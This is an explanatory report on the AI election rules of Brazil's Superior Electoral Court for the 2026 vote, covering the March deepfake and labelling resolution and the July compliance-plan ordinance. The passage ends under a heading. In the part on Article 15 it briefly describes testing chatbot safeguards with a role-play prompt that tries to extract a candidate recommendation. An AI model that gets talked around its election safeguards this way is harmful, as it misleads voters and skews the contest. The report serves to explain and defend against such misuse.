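# The July 2026 Measures of Brazil's Electoral Court Against Illegal AI in Elections

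## The electoral court, the 2026 election and what was decided in July

The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) is Brazil's highest electoral authority. On 27 July 2026, ten weeks before a general election, its president, Kassio Nunes Marques, signed an order on how large internet companies had to show that they would meet their election duties, including those on material made with artificial intelligence (AI). ABC Color's *La Justicia Electoral de Brasil pide a las redes sociales un plan* (2026) reported that the companies had until 16 August to file a compliance plan. In the plan, each company describes what it will do about each duty and how the court can check the result.

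The order is Ordinance 463, which the TSE (2026) published in its gazette on 30 July. An ordinance (*portaria*) is an administrative act that the court's president signs alone. The rules on which AI content is legal in a campaign come from an earlier resolution, number 23.755/2026. A resolution sets binding rules and needs a vote of the court's seven judges. The full court approved this one on 2 March, with a unanimous vote to ban new AI-altered content around the voting days, according to *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026). Nunes Marques, who signed the ordinance, was also the rapporteur for the resolution, meaning the judge who presents the draft and votes first. The TSE (2026) released his vote together with the resolution's text.

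The full court adopted nothing on AI in July, as far as its own announcements show. It closed the half-year with a session on 1 July, at which Nunes Marques reviewed the preparations for the election (TSE, 2026). When it reconvened on 3 August, it amended several election resolutions, but the changes listed in TSE's *Plenário aprova alterações pontuais em resoluções das Eleições 2026* (2026) concern the public campaign fund, audits of the voting system and the work of registry offices. On 16 July, Nunes Marques met seven platform companies, which signed memoranda of cooperation with the court (Correio Braziliense, 2026). The July measures were therefore one ordinance and a set of voluntary commitments, both based on rules from March.

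### A court that writes the rules, runs the vote and hears the disputes

In Brazil, a specialised branch of the judiciary, the Electoral Justice, both runs elections and settles electoral disputes, with the TSE as its highest court. Many countries instead leave the running of elections to a commission or ministry and the disputes to the ordinary courts. In a speech to foreign ambassadors in August 2026, printed in the TSE's *Sessão Informativa para as Embaixadas* (2026), Nunes Marques said Brazil's system has four functions: judicial, administrative, advisory and regulatory.

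Administration is the largest part of the Electoral Justice's work by volume. It keeps the voter register, installs the voting machines (560,011 in 2026) and adds up more than 150 million votes within a few hours. In its advisory role, the TSE answers abstract questions about electoral law from parties and public authorities. In its regulatory role, it issues the resolutions. As a court, it can order content removed from the internet, strip politicians of office and bar them from standing. In 2023 it barred former president Jair Bolsonaro from elected office until 2030.

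Suppose a cloned voice of a presidential candidate starts to circulate in September. The TSE's judges wrote the rule against it. If the candidate's party or a prosecutor complains to the TSE, a single judge can order the platform to remove the clip, and the seven judges can then confirm or overturn that order. The TSE also opens the polling stations on the Sunday of the vote and publishes the count.

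José Antonio Dias Toffoli, one of the seven, defended this concentration of powers at a seminar in the Dominican Republic in late July. According to TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), he argued that the law delegates the adjustment of technology rules to the court, which can therefore respond faster than ordinary legislation allows. He added that Brazilian judges can remove fraudulent content without first receiving a complaint.

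The speed argument carries some weight for AI. MundoCoop, writing about the court's earlier rules, explained that the judges limited AI in campaigns because Congress had failed to regulate it. But it also stressed that the judges must follow electoral law and the Constitution when they write resolutions. Article 105 of the main statute, the Elections Law of 1997, lets the TSE issue the instructions needed to carry out the law, provided that they do not restrict rights or add penalties that the law does not contain. It is fair to question how far this lets the court impose new duties on technology companies when no elected legislature has voted on them. That objection applies to the whole scheme, and acting quickly does not answer it.

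Article 105 also requires the court to issue its resolutions by 5 March of the election year, after hearing the political parties in public. In 2026 the hearings opened on 3 February, and the court voted on the AI rules on 2 March. The deadline helps to explain why the July act was an ordinance. Article 125-B, which the judges had added to their resolution on electoral advertising at Nunes Marques's proposal, already required the compliance plans, and an ordinance could fill in the details after March. The deadline doesn't prevent all later changes to resolutions, though, since the judges were still making small amendments in August.

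Under the Constitution, three of the court's seven judges come from the Supreme Federal Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, STF), the country's constitutional court, and two come from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for ordinary federal law. The president of the republic picks the other two, who are practising lawyers, from lists that the STF draws up. The TSE (2026) named the seven in the record of a session that ended on 8 June 2026. They were Nunes Marques, André Mendonça and Toffoli from the STF, Antonio Carlos Ferreira and Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva from the Superior Court of Justice, and the lawyers Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha. Judges serve for two years and may stay for two more, so the court's membership has often changed by the time it applies a rule it wrote.

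The TSE sits above 27 regional electoral courts, one for each state and one for the Federal District. In a general election, the regional courts are the first to hear cases about governors, senators and deputies, while cases about presidential candidates go straight to the TSE. Most AI disputes in 2026 could therefore begin outside Brasília, before regional judges who had to apply the national rules to local videos. Electoral prosecutors belong to the public prosecution service, not the courts. They can bring their own complaints, and they give opinions in cases that parties and candidates bring. Alexandre Espinosa Bravo Barbosa, the deputy electoral prosecutor-general, represented them before the TSE at that June session.

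### From Cármen Lúcia to Nunes Marques

The TSE's presidency rotates among its members from the STF. Cármen Lúcia became president in June 2024, with Nunes Marques as her deputy. Rede Onda Digital's *Nunes Marques assume vice-presidência do TSE* reported then that she was expected to stay until August 2026, but the handover came earlier. The judges elected Nunes Marques in a symbolic vote, and he took over in May, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's Electoral Court Wants Platform Compliance Plans*. The TSE therefore issued the March rules under her presidency and the July ordinance under his.

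Jair Bolsonaro had appointed Nunes Marques to the STF in 2020, and Bolsonaro's eldest son, Flávio, was running for president. The Rio Times' *Nunes Marques Leads Brazil Electoral Court Before 2026 Vote* pointed out that a judge nominated by the father would oversee an election the son might win. Nunes Marques was the first Bolsonaro appointee to lead the TSE. Observers compared him with Alexandre de Moraes, the STF judge who presided over the TSE during the 2022 election. Moraes had used the office aggressively against disinformation, which Bolsonaro's allies called partisan overreach. Nunes Marques signalled that he would intervene less.

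The court's president got the job through a routine rotation, not because anyone picked him for this election, and he promised "peaceful elections". That answers the suspicion about how he got the job, but not the question of how much one person should decide in it. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE afrouxa regras para big techs em nova versão de portaria* (2026) reported on 29 July that the new version of the ordinance was easier on large technology companies than the earlier one, and that the president had gained functions as the discussion went on. The published text supports the second point. The president decides, for example, whether a company has a good reason to withhold information from the court. Such powers would invite questions under any president, though under Moraes the complaints would probably have come from the other side.

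At the convention that nominated Flávio Bolsonaro, his party showed an AI-made video of his father. By the end of July, Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) had reported that Nunes Marques and Moraes, who remained on the STF, held opposing views of the case.

### The election

Brazilians voted on 4 October 2026, with runoffs on 25 October where no candidate for president or governor had won more than half of the valid votes. They elected a president and vice-president, 27 governors, 54 of the 81 senators, all 513 members of the Chamber of Deputies and 1,059 members of the state and district legislatures. About 158.7 million people were eligible. Voting is compulsory for literate citizens between 18 and 70.

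The main contenders for the presidency were the incumbent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party, and Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator from Rio de Janeiro and the Liberal Party's candidate. A Datafolha poll, which The Rio Times cited when Nunes Marques was elected to lead the court, put Bolsonaro on 46% and Lula on 45%. The first-round result was similar, with Bolsonaro on about 47% and Lula on about 45%. Lula then won the runoff with 51.79% of the valid votes to Bolsonaro's 48.21%, a margin of about 4.4 million votes. Bolsonaro was the first presidential candidate in Brazil to lead the first round and lose the second. After the election, the Liberal Party was the largest party in both houses of Congress.

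It was reasonable to fear a convincing fake in the last days of such a close race, because swaying a few voters could have changed the result. The narrow margin is not evidence that any fake swayed voters.

### The basic terms

*Synthetic content* is the broadest term. It covers images, sound, video and text made or altered with AI or similar technology, whether or not they deceive anyone. Examples include an AI-generated cartoon of Congress and a jingle with a computer-generated voice.

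*TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições* (Richter, 2026) defines the narrower term *deepfake* as the use of AI to create or alter video, photographs or audio so that they realistically imitate the face and voice of real people. The convention video of Jair Bolsonaro fits that everyday description, even though his own party made it and meant it to flatter him. It is harder to say whether the law should treat it as a deepfake, and the TSE narrowed the legal meaning in September 2026.

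The rules use *provider* to mean a company that offers a service over the internet. The ordinance names social networks, private messaging, video hosting, search engines, generative AI and chatbots as examples. The definition is deliberately broad, and each company's duties fit its service. For example, the company behind a chatbot that writes a false statement about a candidate has different duties from the company behind a social network that spreads it.

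*Boosting* (*impulsionamento*) means paying a provider to show a post to more people than would otherwise see it. A campaign might pay for a video to appear in the feeds of young adults in Bahia. Payment changes the provider's position, because the provider has sold the extra reach and has a record of the buyer.

Most of the AI rules apply to *electoral advertising* (*propaganda eleitoral*), the legal category for material meant to win or cost a candidate votes. Even an unpaid post can count if its purpose is to gain votes.

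### The general law on platforms

The election rules add to a general law of platform liability that had recently changed. Under Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, a provider was generally liable for its users' posts only if it had ignored a court order to remove them. In June 2025 the STF held, by eight votes to three, that this gave people too little protection. Correio Braziliense (2025) listed the judgment among the court's main cases of that half-year.

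Since that judgment, a provider can be liable if it leaves clearly unlawful content online after a complaint from the person affected. The STF also presumed liability for unlawful content in paid advertisements and boosted posts, and for content spread by bot networks. It still required a court order for offences against honour, such as defamation, which is important in a campaign because many attacks on candidates are alleged defamation. The electoral statutes and the TSE's own resolutions continue to apply as special rules under the judgment. Two of the three dissenters, Nunes Marques and Mendonça, were president and vice-president of the TSE a year later. Both would have kept more of the old protection for platforms.

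In May 2026 Lula issued two decrees that turned the STF's standards into administrative duties. The Star's *Brazilian president moves to tighten rules on big tech, social media content* described the first as requiring "proactive and proportionate" action against criminal content, such as material linked to violence against women, terrorism, self-harm, trafficking in people or the sexual exploitation of children. Sellers of online advertisements must keep data that would let the authorities trace scammers. A platform may be liable when paid advertising promotes crime and the company has repeatedly failed to prevent illegal activity, though companies may review complaints and are responsible for having effective preventive measures. The second decree, on violence against women, gives platforms two hours after notification to remove intimate images published without consent, which is also relevant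 to sexual deepfakes of women in politics.

The Star noted that Lula was a candidate when he signed the decrees. However, oversight went to the national data protection authority (ANPD), and election lies were not among the crimes the newspaper listed. The TSE's rules were still the most important ones for a forged video of a candidate.

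## The March 2026 rules on AI in campaigns

The TSE's rules on AI are part of its 2019 resolution on electoral advertising, number 23.610. Two of the court's several amendments to it contain nearly everything that applied to AI in 2026. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) introduced the duty to label AI content and the ban on deepfakes, in time for that year's municipal elections. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) kept both and added duties for platforms and AI companies, a rule on the burden of proof, and a ban on new AI content around the voting days. It took effect on 4 March, when the TSE published it.

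Brazilian drafters mark an inserted article with a letter after its number, so Articles 9-B to 9-J come between Articles 9 and 10. The table separates the 2024 rules from the 2026 additions.

| Article | From the 2024 resolution | Added in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9-B, labels | Campaigns must label AI content and name the technology | Technology "equivalent" to AI counts too; platforms that sell boosting must offer a field for declaring AI; voting-period ban |
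| 9-C, deepfakes | Ban on fabricated falsehoods and on deepfakes; loss of candidacy or office | No change |
| 9-D, duty of care | Platforms must act against falsehoods about the election | Judges who suspend a profile must say for how long |
| 9-E, joint liability | Platforms answer for leaving up five kinds of content, including AI content without a proper label | All AI content that breaks the rules; copies of content that a court has ordered down; political violence against women |
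| 9-H, fine | A fine may follow removal | No change |
| 9-I, proof | None | A judge may make the accused prove that content is lawful |
| 9-J, experts | None | Electoral courts may sign agreements with universities and other expert bodies |
| 28, AI tools and removals | No rule on AI tools | AI tools may not give voting advice or make sexual images of candidates; platforms must remove four kinds of content without a court order |

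### What campaigns must label

Article 9-B applies when a campaign uses AI to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. Whoever is responsible for the advertisement must state clearly and prominently that the content is fabricated or manipulated and name the technology used. An audio spot must open with this notice. A still image needs a visible label and a mention in its audio description, the spoken version for blind people. A video must meet the requirements for both audio and still images, and a leaflet needs a label on every page or side with AI material.

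Campaigns do not have to label improvements to picture or sound quality, logos and similar graphics, or the common composite photographs that show a candidate beside an ally. They may use a chatbot or avatar to talk to voters if they label it, but they may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

Under Article 3-C, also from 2024, the rules on labels and deepfakes apply to political content even outside the official campaign, which starts in August. A party that released an AI video in June therefore still had to follow them.

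The 2026 changes to the labelling duty were small. Adding "equivalent technology" makes it harder to escape the rule by arguing that a program isn't AI. The new field for declaring AI prompts advertisers to disclose it when they pay, though the advertisement still needs its label. The voting-period ban covers new AI content showing candidates or public figures even if a campaign has labelled it correctly.

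These rules depend heavily on honesty, since a person who fakes a rival's confession will not disclose it. In the table of suggestions published by the TSE, one participant in the public consultation made this point and proposed that platforms also check file metadata for traces of AI where technically possible. The final resolution does not require this.

### The deepfake ban and its penalties

Article 9-C begins by banning the use of fabricated or manipulated content in electoral advertising to spread notoriously false or decontextualised facts that could harm the balance of the contest or the integrity of the process. The ban covers any medium and applies whether or not the content was made with AI.

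The first paragraph then bans deepfakes, in much broader terms. It forbids using synthetic audio or video to harm or favour a candidacy if the material was digitally made or manipulated to create, replace or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. The ban applies even if the person consented and whether or not the material is deceptive, so a flattering video that a candidate has authorised can still break the rule.

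This is hard to reconcile with the labelling duty in Article 9-B. If every AI-made voice or moving face that helps a candidate is illegal, the duty covers little beyond still images and scenery. Read literally, the ban would apply even to a labelled advertisement with an AI-generated actor who resembles nobody. A participant in the consultation asked the court to limit the ban to realistic imitations with a concrete potential to mislead voters. The TSE rejected the suggestion, and judges had to work out the definition during the campaign. In late September, *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) reported on a project that had found novel interpretations and difficulties in how the electoral courts were applying the AI rules.

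The rules provide for severe penalties. A breach of Article 9-C counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which candidates can lose their registration or, if already elected, their seat. A breach also calls for an investigation under Article 323 of the Electoral Code, which makes it a crime for people to spread claims they know to be false about parties or candidates in electoral advertising. The article also covers anyone who produces, offers or sells a video containing such claims.

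Under TSE's *Resolução nº 23.757* (2026), a companion text that the judges adopted on the same day, unlawful AI content always amounts to misuse of the media, but whether it is also an abuse of political and economic power depends on the circumstances. Cancelling a candidacy or a mandate requires a separate action, in which judges weigh how serious the conduct was. A governor is therefore unlikely to lose office over one crude clip with a few hundred views, even if the wording of Article 9-C suggests otherwise.

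The usual penalty is a fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 under Article 57-D of the Elections Law, which Article 9-H allows judges to add after the content has been removed. Article 9-H refers to breaches of Article 9-C and of the older general duty to check information before using it, but not to breaches of Article 9-B. The resolution therefore provides for removal but no express fine when the only breach is a missing label.

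### Sexual images and violence against women

The 2026 resolution also put duties on the companies that make AI tools. Article 28 now lists things their AI systems must not do, even when a user asks. They may not give voting advice, or create or alter photographs, video or other recordings that contain sex, nudity or pornography involving a candidate of either sex. They also may not produce electoral advertising that amounts to political violence against women, meaning conduct intended to obstruct or restrict women's political rights.

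In his vote, Nunes Marques presented the ban on sexual images mainly as a protection for women. The Observatório de IA nas Eleições, a project that monitors AI in Brazilian elections, had recorded AI-made sexual images during the 2024 campaign, mostly of women who were candidates or public figures. One submission to the consultation cited this finding and argued that such an image harms the woman by humiliating her, whether or not anyone believes it is real.

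The ban applies to the company behind the tool, not to its users. Someone who makes the image at home with a freely downloadable model has no provider to refuse the request. If the result is a video intended to hurt a candidacy, Article 9-C covers it. The deepfake paragraph mentions only audio and video, so a complaint about a still image would have to rely on the general ban on fabricated falsehoods or on the rules against political violence. Those rules do bind the platforms where the image would spread.

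### When a platform shares the liability

Since 2024, Article 9-D has given platforms that carry political content a duty of care over falsehoods that could damage the integrity of the election. They must adopt and publish measures against such falsehoods, refuse to sell paid promotion for them, and assess in each election year how their services affect the electoral process. Once a platform detects such a falsehood, or a user reports it, the platform must stop promoting the content, cut off its advertising income and block access to it without waiting for a court order.

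Article 9-E makes a provider jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if it fails to remove certain content or accounts immediately during the election period. The injured person can therefore pursue the platform as well as the author, who may be anonymous or have no money. The 2024 list of material to be removed included attacks on the democratic order, falsehoods about voting and counting, threats against election officials, hate speech, and AI content that broke the labelling rules.

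The 2026 version widened the AI item to cover synthetic content that breaches any of the resolution's bans. The old wording mentioned only labels, so it missed correctly labeled deepfakes, which are also unlawful. Article 9-E does not define "immediately" in hours or specify how certain a platform must be before it acts.

A provider that knows an electoral court has ordered content removed is now liable for other posts that reproduce, in whole or in part, identical or substantially equivalent content. The complainant does not need a new order for each copy. A judge may also have other platforms notified so that they can act before the content reaches them. In 2024 the TSE had used a similar test for judges, who had to follow its rulings on falsehoods about the voting system even when someone had edited or reworded the post to evade detection. Platforms must now make that comparison themselves,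 which is easy for a cropped video. It is harder for a news report that shows part of the video in order to debunk it, because the report also reproduces the video "in part" and Article 9-E has no express exception for journalism.

Users have some protection, but it is uneven. Article 28 requires platforms to remove four kinds of content without a court order:

- false or technically unsupported claims that discredit the voting system;
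- incitement to crimes against the democratic state;
- posts that encourage the overthrow of the constitutional order;
- political violence against women.

In these cases the platform must tell the user why it removed the post and offer an appeal. The user can also ask a court to restore the post by showing that it was lawful. Article 9-B, under which platforms take down unlabelled AI content, has no equivalent guarantee. The TSE rejected a proposal by the Institute for Research on Internet and Society (IRIS), a Brazilian research group, to add one. The proposal would have required notice, reasons, a statement of whether a person or a machine had flagged the post, and deadlines for the appeal.

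### Who has to prove what

Ordinarily, the person who complains about a video has to show that it breaks the rules. Article 9-I, new in 2026, lets a judge reverse this burden of proof in complaints about AI content. The judge must give reasons, and can do this only when digital manipulation is so technically difficult to prove that the task would be excessively burdensome for the complainant.

Once the burden of proof shifts, the accused must show that the content is lawful by explaining how, and at which stages of production, they used AI, and by proving that the information in it is true. Requiring proof of truth goes well beyond the technical problem that justifies the rule. A campaign can reasonably produce its editing files, but it may find it much harder to prove a claim about an opponent's private conversation, even if no AI was used on the recording.

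Article 9-J addresses the shortage of expertise more directly. It allows electoral courts to sign agreements with universities and other bodies whose specialists in AI and digital forensics can then work on election cases. Candidates and parties may still hire experts from elsewhere. The agreements are optional, so a regional court could have entered the campaign without this help.

### One video, from complaint to penalty

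Suppose that in early September a campaign for governor posts a video in which the rival candidate promises to close the state's largest hospital. She never said it. Someone cloned her voice and animated her face, and the video has no label.

Her lawyers can first report it to the platform through a dedicated channel, which Article 9-E requires providers to offer candidates and parties. The platform must on its own initiative take down AI content that breaks the rules, and it may share the liability if it leaves the video up. The lawyers can also file a complaint with the regional electoral court and ask for an urgent removal order. The Elections Law then gives the campaign two days to respond. Electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser, interviewed in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, estimated that the electoral courts can remove in one or two hours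 what might take ordinary courts a month.

The next morning, a shorter version with a different caption appears on another network. If the judge has notified the company that runs that network of the first order, the company must remove the new version without a second order.

The campaign now claims that the recording is a genuine leak. The candidate's expert suspects a cloned voice but cannot prove it from a compressed file. The judge explains why the proof is too difficult for the candidate and shifts the burden of proof to the campaign. The campaign must then describe how it made the video, including any use of AI, and prove that the candidate made the promise. If the court has an agreement with a university, a specialist there can examine the material. If the campaign cannot account for the file, it is likely to lose.

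The missing label is enough to justify removing the video. Article 9-C also applies because the video imitates her face and voice to harm her candidacy, so an accurate label would not have prevented its removal. The possible fine is up to R$30,000, and her opponent may have to pay as well if she proves that he knew about the video beforehand. Prosecutors may open a criminal investigation, and her party may bring an action to cancel his candidacy or, if he wins, his mandate.

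### How the court wrote the text

On 15 December 2025, Cármen Lúcia put Nunes Marques in charge of revising the election resolutions. He worked with a group of court staff that included an official who handled contact with the data protection authority. The regional electoral courts also sent in proposals. The TSE then published a draft, accepted comments online and held a public hearing on the advertising rules on 4 February.

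The draft advertising resolution received 326 contributions, the second-most of any draft. The TSE counted 1,618 suggestions from the public and the regional courts across all the drafts, 60% more than in the previous cycle.

The draft proposed no change to Articles 9-B and 9-C. One participant complained that the court was keeping its 2024 rules on AI and concentrating on limits to the removal of profiles. The court therefore added the voting-period ban and the declaration field, both in Article 9-B, after the public had seen the draft. People could comment on the 2024 rules, and some of them suggested additions, but they had no official wording of the new rules to comment on.

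The TSE rejected two opposing proposals on AI and kept its existing rule. The first would have banned AI in electoral advertising except to improve picture and sound. Its proposer argued that many of Brazil's roughly 156 million voters don't know what "synthetic content" means, and that a correction seldom reaches the people who saw the fake. The second would have required labels only where AI could mislead, because campaigns now use it for routine editing.

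The court also rejected a proposal for standard label wording and persistent markings inside files. The proposal mentioned C2PA, an open technical standard for recording where a photo or video came from and how it was edited. Another rejected proposal would have required candidates to keep their AI material for 180 days after the election, along with the source file and the name and version of the tool. This would have complemented Article 9-I. A judge can order a campaign to explain how it made a video, but the AI articles do not require the campaign to keep the files that would show how.

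For each of these AI proposals, the published table gives only the rapporteur's verdict (accepted, partly accepted or rejected), without the court's reasons. The long explanations in the table come from the people who made the suggestions. The verdicts also do not always match the final text. The TSE marked two proposals for a declaration field as rejected, yet the resolution includes one. It also rejected a proposal for codes of conduct that would have covered 15 listed articles and served as a condition for selling political boosting. Article 125-B, on compliance plans, lists the same articles plus two more and imposes the same condition. Nunes Marques credited that article to his fellow judges, naming Gilmar Mendes, Villas Bôas Cueva and Azevedo Marques.

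The court accepted some objections to the draft, which would have allowed judges to demand detailed reports from platforms on how they had dealt with unlawful content. The court dropped this power after one critic called it redundant, given the general duty of transparency. It also dropped a clause that would have let private citizens pay to boost criticism of the government before the campaign, after several participants warned of hidden campaign money. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, credited civil-society groups with another change, a ban on paying people to post political content on their own accounts. The ban covers competitions and prizes as well as direct payment, but not spontaneous posts.

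Nunes Marques thanked the Electoral Prosecutor-General's office for "valuable" contributions, but his vote did not list them. In the public table, the proposal closest to a tougher financial penalty is unattributed. It called for a fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 for using manipulated content, including AI content, to spread falsehoods. Article 57-D already sets those amounts, so the change would have made the fine legally more secure but no larger. According to the proposal, Article 57-D mainly concerns anonymous posts, and lawyers still disputed its use against false content even though the TSE had approved that use. The court rejected this proposal too.

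The vote on 2 March was short. Nunes Marques told his colleagues that the changes were not meant to threaten and punish those taking part in the election. He wanted to leave campaigning in the physical world freer, since algorithms cannot distort it, and to set firm limits online. Cármen Lúcia said the judges already knew the proposal in detail and asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody did, so any arguments the seven judges had about AI took place before the session.

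### The objections and the court's answers

Article 373 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure already lets judges shift the burden of proof when one side would find proof excessively difficult, as long as they give reasons and do not set the other side an impossible task. Shifting the burden can make people prove their innocence, but the March 2026 rule concerns electoral complaints, not criminal trials. It seems fair to apply it to a campaign that made its own video, since the campaign has the files. It is much less fair to a voter who reposted a clip and knows nothing about its origin.

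Another risk is that a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. A researcher who had studied deepfake cases in the electoral courts raised this in the consultation and wanted the resolution to deal with such false claims, but the TSE declined. Under Article 9-I, the politician could ask the judge to make the publisher prove that the recording is authentic. The only real safeguard is the requirement that the judge give reasons for the decision, and its value depends on the judge.

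Removal without a court order is a more serious problem. Under these rules, a platform shares the liability if it keeps an unlawful video, but risks little more than an order to restore a lawful one it deletes. One participant warned that this would give a form of police power to automated systems that cannot recognise irony or satire, and asked for human review of political speech that was not flagrantly unlawful. The court refused on the ground, set out in Article 9-D, that platforms' duty of care comes with their social role and does not depend on a judge's notice.

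Immediate removal works well for a fake announcement that the election has moved to Monday, because a few hours' delay could keep people from voting. It is harder to justify for mockery of a candidate. The Supreme Federal Court's 2025 judgment kept the requirement of a court order for offences against honour, but the electoral rules may require platforms to remove an AI video that insults a candidate at once. The user can go to court, but restoring the post after polling day is of little use. The electoral court was more cautious about whole accounts, and the new Article 38-A lets platforms delete profiles on their own initiative only if the profiles are fake or automated.

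A fine of R$30,000 is trivial for a presidential campaign. Article 105 of the Elections Law bars the court from adding penalties, as Nunes Marques acknowledged in his vote on the TSE's companion resolution, so only Congress could raise the fines. The threat of losing office is supposed to deter offenders, but it is remote for most of them and does not apply to supporters who aren't candidates. Judges have few penalties between a small fine and loss of office.

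Private messaging is the largest gap in the rules. Under Article 33, the advertising rules do not apply to messages that individuals send consensually, one to one or in restricted groups. The fake hospital video could pass through hundreds of family chats with no label, and no platform would have a duty under these rules to stop it. The exemption protects ordinary conversation, and it would be hard to enforce rules in such chats without reading them. However, the companion resolution expressly includes messaging among the channels through which a campaign can misuse the media, so a campaign that organises the distribution of a fake can still face punishment if someone can trace it back.

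The most difficult question is whether a court may impose such duties without a statute. Neisser told Courthouse News that a resolution cannot create a new crime or unlawful act, though Congress gave the court wider authority over digital technology in 2009. Both AI resolutions cite Article 57-J of the Elections Law, which requires the TSE to regulate internet campaigning according to the technology available at each election. The Supreme Federal Court also supported the TSE in October 2022, when it refused to suspend an earlier resolution that sped up the removal of election falsehoods.

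The labelling duty seems to fall within that authority. The penalties in Article 9-C are based on existing law, although treating every deepfake as an abuse of power comes close to creating a new offence. Platform liability has a weaker legal basis. Article 57-B of the Elections Law makes a company that sells boosting liable for boosted content only if it disobeys a specific court order, while the resolution requires action much earlier. The 2025 judgment moved the general law in the same direction as the resolution, but Congress has not amended Article 57-B.

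The duties on AI companies have the least statutory support. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, called the regulation of AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory". João Victor Archegas, a researcher at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio, thought many of the rules were important for a fair election, but warned that they turned the TSE into a regulator of digital platforms. He also warned that companies might have to change the structure of their AI systems, since they could hardly build a separate version of a model for one election.

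He doubted that foreign companies would comply easily. Barcellos was more confident because the electoral courts had already suspended accounts and entire platforms, and could always act against the candidates and parties who benefited. Neisser pointed out that the court had been exchanging information with social networks since 2018 but had no such relationship with OpenAI. He did not expect one in time for the October vote.

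## The July 2026 ordinance on compliance plans

Article 125-B requires compliance plans so that the court can check whether platforms and AI companies meet their duties under the March resolution. Each measure in a plan needs a deadline, an expected result and a path to that result. Ordinance 463 supplies the details. The text that the TSE published has 32 articles and sorts the duties into ten categories, from obeying court orders to protecting personal data. It places no new restrictions on what campaigns or voters may post.

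### Who had to file

Article 3 covers three kinds of service:

- services that let people publish, share, recommend, index or promote political content made by others, even if they sell no political advertising;
- messaging services with public channels, open groups or broadcast lists of unlimited reach;
- services with which users can generate synthetic content.

The duty to file a plan applies to companies with more than five million monthly active users in Brazil. A corporate group counts the users of all its services together, so a little-used image generator is covered if its owner also runs a large social network. A start-up with a voice-cloning tool and two million users does not have to file, but the TSE can demand a simplified plan from a smaller company if its service has a significant effect on the election. That power makes sense for AI because one person with a cloning program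 can reach millions through someone else's network, so the number of people who use a tool is a poor guide to how many people see its output.

The ordinance exempts email providers for personal correspondence, as well as services mainly for closed video or voice meetings. It also exempts educational services, such as non-profit encyclopedias, scientific repositories and platforms for sharing open-source software. The last exemption is for services that mostly offer edited or licensed material, such as news sites and music streaming. The open-source exemption may extend to sites where people download AI models to run at home, though the ordinance does not mention models. Exempt companies must still obey the rest of electoral law.

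### Why a general promise did not count

Article 4 requires a provider's plan to give specific measures with their deadlines, criteria and controls. A provider cannot prove compliance by declaring it, and the article expressly rejects generic commitments, statements of intent and abstract descriptions of company policy.

Suppose a video platform writes that it takes deepfakes seriously and removes them promptly. That entry fails, since it has no date, no criterion for a deepfake and no way to check the claim. An acceptable entry might state that from 16 August a detection program will scan every uploaded video that names a presidential candidate, and that a person will review each match. The platform might then set itself the goal of reviewing 95% of matches within two hours by mid-September. The court could ask for the review log and see whether it did. (These figures are invented, as the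 ordinance prescribes none.)

Article 7 also bars companies from restating the legal duty as the expected result. When they cannot count a result, they may describe it in words if they explain how they will judge it. If the data will exist only once the campaign is under way, a company can commit to collecting them and describe its method. The targets are not fixed quotas for removing content, and companies do not guarantee results that depend on things outside their control.

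Other clauses favour the companies by letting them choose their own technical means and by limiting the court to requesting the detail strictly necessary to check compliance. A company could cite that limit to justify a short plan, but the court could reply that the rules do not accept a bare declaration as proof. Nunes Marques would settle such a dispute as the court's president, since Article 10 lets the president order a company to complete or correct its plan.

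### What a plan had to contain on AI

Article 15 deals with generative AI and chatbots. The company has to describe:

- safeguards that stop its systems from favouring candidates or parties, or recommending a vote;
- safeguards against non-consensual sexual content about candidates, and against advertising that amounts to political violence against women;
- its means of preventing, detecting and blocking attempts to get around those safeguards;
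- how it identifies synthetic content in unpaid posts, including the format and visibility of the label;
- whether and how often it tests the safeguards, before and during the election period.

In such tests, people try to make a system break its rules, for example by asking a chatbot to play a campaign manager who has to name the better candidate. The company sends the specific results only to the court and may leave them out of its December report. The headline of Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda big techs explicarem moderação de conteúdo eleitoral* (2026) stressed that the ordinance allowed secrecy over AI data. Before the vote, there is good reason for secrecy because a list of prompts that worked would help people misuse the systems, but that reason is much weaker after the election. Article 8 does require a public indicator of results for every measure, so a company could publish the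 share of test prompts its system refused and withhold the prompts.

None of the five items concerns accuracy, so a company can answer all of them in full without estimating how often its chatbot gives the wrong voting date or invents a criminal record for a candidate.

For the voting-period ban, Article 16 requires a mechanism that automatically blocks the reposting and boosting of AI content, suspends chatbots and avatars that do not identify themselves as such, and switches off paid advertisements. The plan must name the parts of the service covered and explain how the company will prevent exceptions caused by location, system clocks or different interfaces. Brazil has four time zones, so differences in location and clock settings could cause such exceptions. The company also needs a contingency plan that states who acts if the automatic switch fails and the maximum time a manual shutdown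 would take.

An automatic switch works only on content that its author has labelled as AI-made or a detector has flagged, so it does not stop an unlabelled fake that the detector misses on the eve of the vote.

Article 18 covers paid posts. The March resolution required a field in which advertisers declare their use of AI. In its plan, a platform must now explain how it makes advertisers fill in that field, verifies their answers and attaches them to the advertisement's record. Verification is the useful addition, although the ordinance doesn't set a minimum standard for it. The platform must also describe its public library of advertisements and explain how it keeps the advertiser's name attached when people forward a post and how it screens out predominantly negative advertisements. Search engines must explain how they handle advertisers who buy an opponent's name as a keyword.

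Under Article 19, platforms that ban political advertising in their terms of use cannot rely on the ban alone. If the electoral courts find that such a platform carried paid electoral content, the rules for sellers of boosting apply to it, unless its plan documents the steps it had already taken to keep that content out.

### Moderation, fake accounts and risk

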